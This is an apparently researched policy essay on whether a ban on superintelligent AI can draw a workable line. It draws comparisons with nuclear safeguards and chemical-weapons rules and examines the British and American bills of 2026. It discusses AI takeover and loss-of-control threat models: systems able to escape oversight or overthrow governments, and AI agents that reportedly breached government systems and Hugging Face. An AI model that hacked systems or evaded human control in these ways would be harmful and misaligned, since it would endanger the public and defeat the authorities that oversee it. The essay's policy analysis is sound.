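American policy on risky biology has recently become less willing to accept good intentions as a defence. Under rules announced in July 2026, the government will not fund research that seeks certain dangerous outcomes, achieves them or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or helping it to evade detection. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes this as a shift from lists of germs to a broader assessment of risk.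 Some projects that might fall under the ban can still get funding after an independent body reviews their risks and benefits. This approach may be a good way to regulate a laboratory, but it depends on expert predictions, and a non-expert couldn't tell whether anybody had crossed the line.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is an example of a taboo with a disputed boundary. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a "method of warfare", a phrase the treaty leaves undefined. The United States has long reserved the right to use it for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing downed aircrew. Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002 with an anaesthetic gas that killed more than 120 hostages, and Russia could describe this as law enforcement. It took until 2021 for the treaty's members to decide that law enforcement didn't cover spraying such chemicals.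 The treaty's inspectors have since found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches.

Schelling's worry about "some gas" has a historical basis, since armies in the First World War tried irritants before they turned to chlorine. But decades of argument over tear gas haven't made nerve agents acceptable. When the Syrian government used sarin, it denied doing so, and much of the world condemned it. A taboo can apparently survive disagreement about borderline cases if nobody disputes the central ones.

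For AI, the centre would be a system that everyone recognised as superintelligent. If campaigners are right about the danger, a taboo has to stop developers before they build such a system, so it would have to work at the edge, where agreement is weakest.

### Counting kilograms

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Because they can't measure intent, they measure the amount of material. They use a threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that bomb makers need, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and the agency calls uranium highly enriched once that share reaches 20%.

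None of these numbers marks a sharp change in the physics. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the agency's figure allows for material lost in manufacturing. Critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued in the 1990s that skilled designers could build a bomb with far less and that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth. Weapon designers prefer uranium enriched to around 90%. A bomb made with uranium enriched to 20% would be impractically large, but a plant that has reached 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work of getting to 90%, because the early stages take by far the most work.

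A country may hold a significant quantity of nuclear material, or enrich uranium beyond 20%, without breaking the basic safeguards rules, provided it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use under inspection. It may not divert any plutonium, even less than the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Inspectors use the significant quantity to set how large a loss they should be able to detect. They aim to detect such a loss within a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. This is hard in a big plant. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error in its accounts would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

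A secret bomb programme brings disgrace, while kilogram thresholds for nuclear material give other governments a chance to notice one in time. A similar arrangement might suit AI better than a taboo on a number. Officials could use measurements to decide when to investigate, without anyone having to feel horror at the measurement itself.

### What AI shares with these cases

AI shares the difficulties of all these cases: its abilities grow by degrees, most of its uses are peaceful, and experts disagree about where the line falls. Like embryo research, it has a professional community whose members publish results and care what colleagues think of them. But embryo researchers never had investors waiting for them to go past the 14-day limit.

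The main thing AI lacks is a physical substance to count. Plutonium is hard to make and impossible to copy, so if 8 kilograms turn up in one building, they are missing from another. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it to another country without any inventory showing a loss. The amount of plutonium in a bomb also changes slowly, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Limits on training compute are attractive partly because the chips that train models are physical, but counting chips is more like counting the machines that enrich uranium than weighing the uranium.

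AI also has no separate military use that governments could remove without affecting its other uses. Armies can give up sarin while farms and hospitals keep nearly all the benefits of chemistry. But the planning, programming and persuasion skills that might make a general-purpose model dangerous are the same ones that customers pay for.

### Leaving narrow systems free

Supporters of a ban answer the dual-use objection by limiting what they would forbid. They argue that designing a vaccine doesn't require superintelligence. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal, yet it can't do unrelated tasks such as planning a meal. A ban only on systems that far exceed people at nearly everything would still allow such tools and, in principle, today's general-purpose models.

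Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But a ban on superintelligence is not meant to prevent this, and the police can still arrest someone who misuses a narrow tool.

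The critics' better reply is that some problems are too broad for narrow tools. Preventing a pandemic involves biology, but also factories, borders and persuading frightened people to accept an injection. If a superintelligence could solve such problems years sooner, people would die because of the ban, and an exemption for protein software wouldn't save them. Nobody knows how many, because nobody knows how far narrow tools and existing models can go. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everybody will readily accept a ban despite those deaths, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand has much less reason to, and a clearer line won't settle their disagreement.

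## Can "superintelligence" itself be the line?

A ban that covers only superintelligence needs a definition of it, and writers have offered definitions for sixty years. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and people would fall far behind.

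Later writers kept Good's outline but changed most of his words. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) follows Bostrom in defining superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence refers to systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop such systems, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which presents the treaty, refers to AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

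| Definition | Which tasks | Compared with whom | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | all intellectual activities | any person, however clever | far |
| Bostrom (2014) | virtually all domains of interest | humans | greatly |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | significantly |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | all cognitive tasks | humans | substantially |

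These differences would matter when judging a real system. Suppose a model beats every human at 900 of 1,000 listed cognitive tasks. It easily passes a test that requires "most" tasks, the word in Hardin's account of the Statement, but it fails one that requires "all", and would still fail at 999. Under the second test, the developer of a system that outclassed humanity almost everywhere could deny having built a superintelligence by pointing to one thing it did badly. Good's argument also depends on something close to "all", because a machine that excelled at most tasks might be mediocre at designing machines.

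"Humans" is just as vague. It could mean a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, or everybody working together. A machine might outthink any single engineer and still be unable to do what an aircraft manufacturer does with thousands of them. ControlAI's draft bill sets a collective standard by using armies and governments as the comparison. None of the four definitions gives a number for how far a machine must surpass humans.

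They also leave out autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without people directing it. A superintelligence that only answered questions would satisfy all four. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for autonomy, such as "self-sustaining AI" for a system that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They note that such a system could arrive before or after human-level AI.

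### Ten domains and one score

The most detailed attempt to measure AI progress stops at the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of more than thirty that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from about a century of test results. They took ten broad domains from it and gave each a tenth of the marks. For each domain, they adapted the kinds of task that psychologists set for people, such as recalling a story, mentally rotating a shape or working out an unstated rule. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

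| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

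GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". A single score is a useful summary of a person's mental ability because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do fairly well on others. It is much less useful for a system with a jagged profile.

The total also depends on how one combines the domain scores. GPT-5 gets 97% if one averages its three best domains, 63% if one leaves out memory storage, and zero if one judges it by its worst domain. Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple sum, although they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which would seem to favour something closer to the worst-domain method. They concede that their total "could be misleading", since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole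 profile of domain scores.

The framework also describes tasks rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone may grade a system on them, so different people can arrive at different totals. This is reasonable for research, but two governments trying to enforce a threshold would again be comparing their own private judgments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies further choices that the underlying psychology doesn't settle, including how to weight the domains, what memory aids to allow, and whether a task counts if the system performs it only when prompted.

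A more basic problem is that the scale's maximum is too low to mark a line at superintelligence. Its mathematics domain goes up only to calculus, and GPT-5 had already earned all ten points in 2025. A later model that solved a problem no human had ever solved would also get ten points.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had said much the same in March, according to Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). Between those two statements,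 TechSpot reported, he described the milestone as senseless.

OpenAI's best evidence was a test called ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's launch post claimed a score of 99.9%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, one for each harness it used. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use memory features that its developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could build on earlier work.

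ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At the "low" reasoning-effort setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. The model and the type of puzzle were the same throughout.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large jump.

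The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a real AGI should be able to solve the games with it. For a ban on dangerous systems, though, the higher score seems more relevant, because nobody who meant to use such a system would switch off its memory. But that score relies on features the developer supplies and on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, and rival governments would want a score they could check for themselves.

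ARC Prize praised Astra but declined to call it AGI. It noted that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it had warned at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also acknowledged that it had wrongly predicted that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

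Marcus objected that Huang's announcement offered "no evidence and no definitions" and tried to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. But he found the model itself "pretty impressive", according to a quote gleem posted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that he had helped write a definition of AGI, then relied on ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. But the first stage of those criteria requires only competence in a specific domain under close supervision, which is a low bar for general intelligence.

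All these people were looking at the same model in the same week, and several had written down their criteria beforehand. They were also arguing about AGI, a lower threshold that can at least be compared with ordinary human performance, whereas superintelligence lies beyond anything people have seen.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By 19 November, the models that had followed Astra included GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put all three within four points of each other on a popular index of AI ability, but no score on that index marks where superintelligence would begin.

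The next day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran four checks and found no errors, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

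Elon Musk wrote on 22 November that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence"; NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, was more cautious than Musk and wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

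Musk was judging AI by what it does best and LeCun by what it can't do, and the usual definitions don't clearly rule out either approach. If driving isn't a cognitive task, LeCun's example fails, though he could presumably find another. If it is, a definition that requires "all" tasks excludes Claude, while one that requires "most" leaves open whether it qualifies.

It is also unclear how much of the achievement was Claude's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for the technique that didn't carry over. Claude then worked out a crucial part, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude contributed.

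The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as clear a public event as AI is likely to produce. The problem was famous, and experts with no stake in Anthropic could confirm the answer. But the proof settled nothing about superintelligence, because nobody had agreed in advance that it would count. Campaigners could try to choose such events beforehand, but they would then have to explain why a machine that had done one impressive thing was too dangerous to exist.

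### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, breaks the idea into parts. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) distinguished generality from capability and warned against expecting a sudden step to something worth calling AGI. In a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he added autonomy and drew the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He suggested reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence".

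This makes some cases easy. AlphaFold is superb at one task but lacks breadth and autonomy. A chatbot that waits for questions has breadth and ability but little autonomy. A robot taxi is autonomous but can do little besides drive. The proposal permits all of these systems, so it answers the dual-use objection better than "superintelligence" does. It would also stop developers earlier, since a system could be high in autonomy, breadth and ability without far exceeding the best humans at everything.

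Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three to see. An office manager can tell whether software asks before it sends a payment. But autonomy often depends on how someone sets a model up. Aguirre noted in 2024 that a "wrapper", meaning software around a language model, could make it pursue goals, and he estimated a 90% chance that known techniques would bring AI to a high human level of agency. A customer might therefore push a permitted model over the line in an afternoon, after its developer had passed every inspection.

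Near the boundary, the proposal replaces one vague quantity with three, because observers would have to agree on what counts as "high" autonomy, generality and intelligence. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to classify, since a mathematician chose the problem and the starting point but could not fully follow the later steps.

Developers can also cross such a line without everyone noticing. Aguirre's earlier essay placed the forbidden region "significantly past the capability of today's frontier systems", which were then GPT-4 and its rivals. By that wording, developers have already crossed the line, probably some time in 2025, but no particular release made this obvious to everyone. Aguirre did propose enforcing the line with a hard limit on computing power, which would not require anyone to judge whether a system had crossed it.

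### A plain word and a late alarm

The word "superintelligence" still has one advantage over a more exact term: people understand the worry without a technical explanation. Aguirre remarks that "don't build machines smarter than us" probably sounds sane to most people, even though he found the position rare among AI researchers. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement, and they didn't need technical knowledge to do so. Vagueness may even have helped, since people with quite different machines in mind could all sign. But it stops helping once the signatories have to decide together whether a particular company has broken the taboo.

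The word "superintelligence" may also stop alarming people. It sounds frightening partly because it refers to something in the future. If well-known people announce its arrival every few months and life goes on as before, the public could reasonably conclude that it was nothing to fear. People might then be unconcerned when a more dangerous system is given the same name.

A more serious weakness is that inspectors may recognize superintelligence too late. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. In July 2026, before Astra, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had an interest in showing this, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way. The ability was there before the official test detected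 it, so an inspector who relied on that test could have cleared a system well after it had crossed the line.

A late verdict may also leave little time to act. Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to do AI research could lead to far superhuman systems within months or a few years. Experts were disagreeing about the Riemann proof in less than a week, and nobody knows how long they would take to reach a consensus.

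One way round this is to condemn the attempt rather than wait for the result. The Statement calls for a prohibition on *developing* superintelligence, and some companies openly say that this is their aim. Wang's division at Meta, for example, is called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Outsiders can object to such a company without measuring anything. A company could rename its laboratory and carry on, much as a weapons programme can pass for vaccine research, but it would then have to recruit staff and raise money without mentioning its main ambition, which would be a real disadvantage.

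MIRI's draft treaty also sets its line before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and they would enforce this by limiting computing power and research. They use "superintelligence" to explain the treaty's purpose, but they use other measures to decide when developers must stop, much as nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium. A similar taboo could keep the frightening word, but it would also need a second line that people could recognize in time to stop.

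## Can loss of human control be the line, as the 2026 bills propose?

A law can ban an AI system based on what it could do to the people in charge, without settling how intelligent it is. ControlAI's draft bill for Britain does this by defining superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

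An effects-based definition like this avoids much of the dispute over Claude and the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun could object that a superintelligence should be able to drive a car, but if a system could disable an army, its driving ability would not matter. Ordinary people can also see what is wrong with building such a system. A company that might be proud to announce the first superintelligence would win few admirers by announcing the first product able to overthrow a state.

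### Power without disobedience

Sobel's bill would ban even a system that obeyed its makers perfectly, if it were powerful enough to defeat the authorities. Campaigners usually describe a narrower danger, a machine that nobody directs. When Sobel introduced the bill, he told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

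An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, came closer to the usual sense of loss of control. It describes superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The later draft's definition doesn't require a system to act autonomously or escape oversight.

The American sponsors seem to want this breadth too. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The breadth makes sense because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a system was going to disobey, and a government that lost power to a company's system would be harmed even if the system obeyed the company. But it means both bills prohibit the power to defeat human control,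 whether or not anyone has lost control.

The British definition doesn't require a system to be general, or even especially intelligent. Read literally, it might cover a fleet of armed drones whose software did one thing well, if the drones could defeat the army. The ban would bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence couldn't build such a fleet either. That is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that AI development for defence could continue.

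### The British bill

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition from the bill that is almost word for word the same as the one in ControlAI's draft, so the draft is probably a good guide to the rest of the bill.

Most of the draft concerns precursors, which lead towards superintelligence without being superintelligence themselves. One is computing capacity. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of who received it, how much they received and, as far as the supplier knew, what it was for. Another is automated AI research, which would be an offence in itself.

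The draft also lists four dangerous skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with people doing no more than approving its work or carrying out its instructions. A system that chooses a target and breaks in while a hacker only pays for the computers is acting independently, but a chatbot that the hacker directs through every step of the attack is not.

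Under the draft, a developer who sets out to materially improve one of these skills is facilitating the development of superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have the model destroyed.

Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could also order a developer, even one that had broken no rule, to stop specified work if one of the skills was approaching a level that put national security at risk. The order could last up to six months and be renewed.

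Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The group included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. It has also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

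That argument also applies to Sobel's bill. Under ControlAI's draft, a company would commit no offence by developing superintelligence wholly outside the United Kingdom, although running it in Britain would be a crime. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. This might eventually work, but British law cannot oblige other countries to agree to a ban.

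The House of Commons set the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists at least eleven other bills for that day. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill introduced by an individual MP is unlikely to progress unless it is high in the queue or nobody objects to it. A 2025 record on Westminster Brief shows MPs putting off one such bill after another by calling "Object".

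MPs probably didn't debate Sobel's bill that day. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that stresses control more than "superintelligence" does.

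### The American bill

Sanders and Casar kept a test of cleverness and added a test of power, so a system that met either one would be a superintelligence. Their descriptions of the bill changed between 3 September, when they announced it, and 23 September, when they introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493.

| | Summary of 3 September | Announcement of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverness | "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" |
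| Systems that people could easily modify to reach that level | covered | not mentioned |
| Power | able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The earlier wording might have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, it matched a well-educated adult in mathematics and in reading and writing, and came close in general knowledge. A prosecutor could fairly call the tasks in those three areas a broad range. Under the later wording, a model would have to surpass people in at least six of the ten domains, and GPT-5 had only matched them in two.

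The phrase about easily modified systems in Sanders and Casar's summary also matters more than it seems to. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles once it could use OpenAI's memory features. If the law didn't cover easy modifications, a developer could sell a model just below the line and leave the customer to add the part that would put it over.

"Undermining" a government is far easier than overthrowing it. A convincing forgery released at a bad time could be enough. The summary tied "undermining" to disempowering humanity, so a court might have ignored such a minor case, but dropping the word made the test of power clearer.

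These changes narrowed the definition of superintelligence, but the bill's list of precursors makes the ban much wider again. According to Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of the six.

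The bill would pause advanced AI, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

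### GPT-6 Astra under both bills

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released Astra. Brockman suggested that the model might qualify as AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. That is close to what the sponsors wanted to make a crime under the bill's wording that day.

The table applies the provisions to Astra. The verdicts are a reading of the published wording, since no court has considered either bill.

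| Provision | What a court would have to find | Would it cover Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| US, cleverness, 3 September | Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
| US, cleverness, 23 September | Astra surpasses people across most domains | Open to argument |
| US, power | Astra could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
| US, precursors | Astra has one of the six characteristics | Probably |
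| UK, superintelligence | Astra could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the authorities | Probably not |
| UK, precursors | A developer working in Britain set out to improve one of the four skills materially | Possibly, depending on how and where OpenAI trained it |

The two tests of power are the easiest to apply. Astra can do impressive things on a computer, but there is no good evidence that it could depose a government. The British test is a little more open to argument because it uses the word "circumvent". Davies reports that AI agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and a prosecutor might argue that a similar breach in London circumvented the authorities. But a breach can do that without seriously damaging national security, as a burglary at a police station would.

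The American precursor clause is a greater problem for OpenAI. The sponsors' press release says that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". OpenAI's earlier models broke into Hugging Face in July, so it would be surprising if Astra couldn't hack at all. Astra would therefore probably be illegal under the bill, even though it probably doesn't meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

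### A ban on models already in use

Reason makes this its main objection. On its reading, the bill would criminalise current AI for what future AI might do, and would penalise reckless developers as well as those who broke the law on purpose. It cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" it, without any such qualifier.

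The objection is largely correct about the wording, but the sponsors might accept much of it. Casar said in the September press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The bill also gives the new department the job of removing dangerous abilities, which would be pointless if the sponsors thought no existing model had any. The sponsors appear to want to stop some of what companies are doing now.

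Banning precursors may be sensible law, but it weakens the claim that the line is drawn at loss of control. A precursor is something that could lead to a system that could disempower humanity. Because that definition contains two "coulds", it can cover systems very different from the ones people fear. Someone who would be horrified by a machine able to overthrow Congress may feel nothing about the assistant that helps her write software, even if the same bill bans both.

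### Proving what a system could do

We can predict that a hammer will break a window without testing it, because we have seen similar windows break. A court deciding whether a new AI model could overthrow a government would have no earlier examples to compare it with, because nobody has seen an AI system do so. The only conclusive test would be to let the model overthrow a government, which would be a catastrophe.

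Testers can get partial evidence by checking whether a model breaks into a simulated network or persuades volunteers to hand over money. But drawing an overall conclusion from the results takes judgement, because a system that does well on each test might still fail to combine those skills over months against people trying to stop it. A system could also fail every test but succeed in real life with more computers and some human helpers.

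A system's power over the authorities also depends on how well they can defend themselves. If the police and the army fixed the weaknesses in their computers, a model that had been a superintelligence under the British definition might stop being one, even though nobody had changed the model. It might still be one in a country with weaker defences. This is a serious drawback for a line that is supposed to look the same to everyone, wherever they are. An international version would have to name the governments that a system must be unable to defeat, and a threshold based on the weakest would be much stricter than one based on the strongest.

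The British drafters spare prosecutors from having to prove the hardest point, which is that the model could defeat the army. A prosecutor can rely on recklessness instead, and under ControlAI's draft the court presumes that the developer ran a substantial risk once the work has materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecutor still has to show that the developer acted unreasonably.

An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. Regulations could name tests and thresholds, but these would only be evidence, which the court could reject. Suppose a new model breaks into 45% of the computers in a test, where its predecessor managed 40%. One expert might call this meaningful, and another might attribute it to luck or an easier set of computers. In practice, developers would be tracking a scale of hacking ability,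 even though the definition of superintelligence was supposed to avoid relying on a scale of intelligence.

The draft also measures how much a model's capabilities increase rather than how capable it is. If a student's model went from useless at hacking to merely bad, that could be a meaningful increase, although the model would be no threat to anyone. The draft deals with this partly by requiring the burden of the rules to be proportionate to the risk. It also gives individuals a defence if they did not intend to do the forbidden work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. These provisions would help the student in court but wouldn't make it clearer where the line was.

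### The cost of stopping early

Broad precursor rules also raise the dual-use objection again, because the abilities on both lists have good uses. A model that finds a security flaw in a hospital's computers can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal get in. A company that trained such a model to protect hospitals might materially improve the model's ability to attack them, and under the British draft, intending to produce benefits would not be a defence. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes.

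The refusal to consider good intentions fits the campaigners' fear that well-meaning companies will lose control of what they build. But it would do much less harm if it applied only to superintelligence. Once it applies to improvements in hacking or drone development, it includes much work that would never have led to a superintelligence.

Miotti replies that ControlAI's proposals are not about AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. The draft gives this some support. Before restricting the four skills, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduced a specific risk and why the rules together went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

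But those rules must also cover abilities that could spill over into the four skills, most obviously programming, which customers pay for. Depending on how cautious the Home Secretary is, the regulations could restrict a large part of the industry or almost none of it, so the ban's economic effect is hard to estimate until they are written.

A taboo could drop the precursor rules and cover only the central case, a system built to be able to defeat a government. Hardly anyone would defend building such a system, but a company that built one would be unlikely to admit it. A developer accused of doing so could say that its product was a research assistant, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise unless the assistant had already done something terrible.

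### After the midterms

The Los Angeles Times described the American bill's odds as long, because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Trump had told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in the November midterm elections.

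The election didn't change the bill's immediate position. The old Congress sits until early January 2027, when every bill it hasn't passed lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. If the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Casar already seems to be preparing a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans, according to Reason. He had posted "Ban RSI" on X a few days earlier.

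## Can recursive self-improvement be the line?

Casar's slogan "Ban RSI" refers to recursive self-improvement, which people define in very different ways. Two METR researchers sorted the definitions in a 2026 note. Everyone agrees that it involves AI helping to make better AI. Some people count any such help, while others count it only once the help makes the rate of progress itself keep rising, or once AI improves itself with no people involved. It is already happening by the loosest definition, but Anthropic says it has not reached the strictest.

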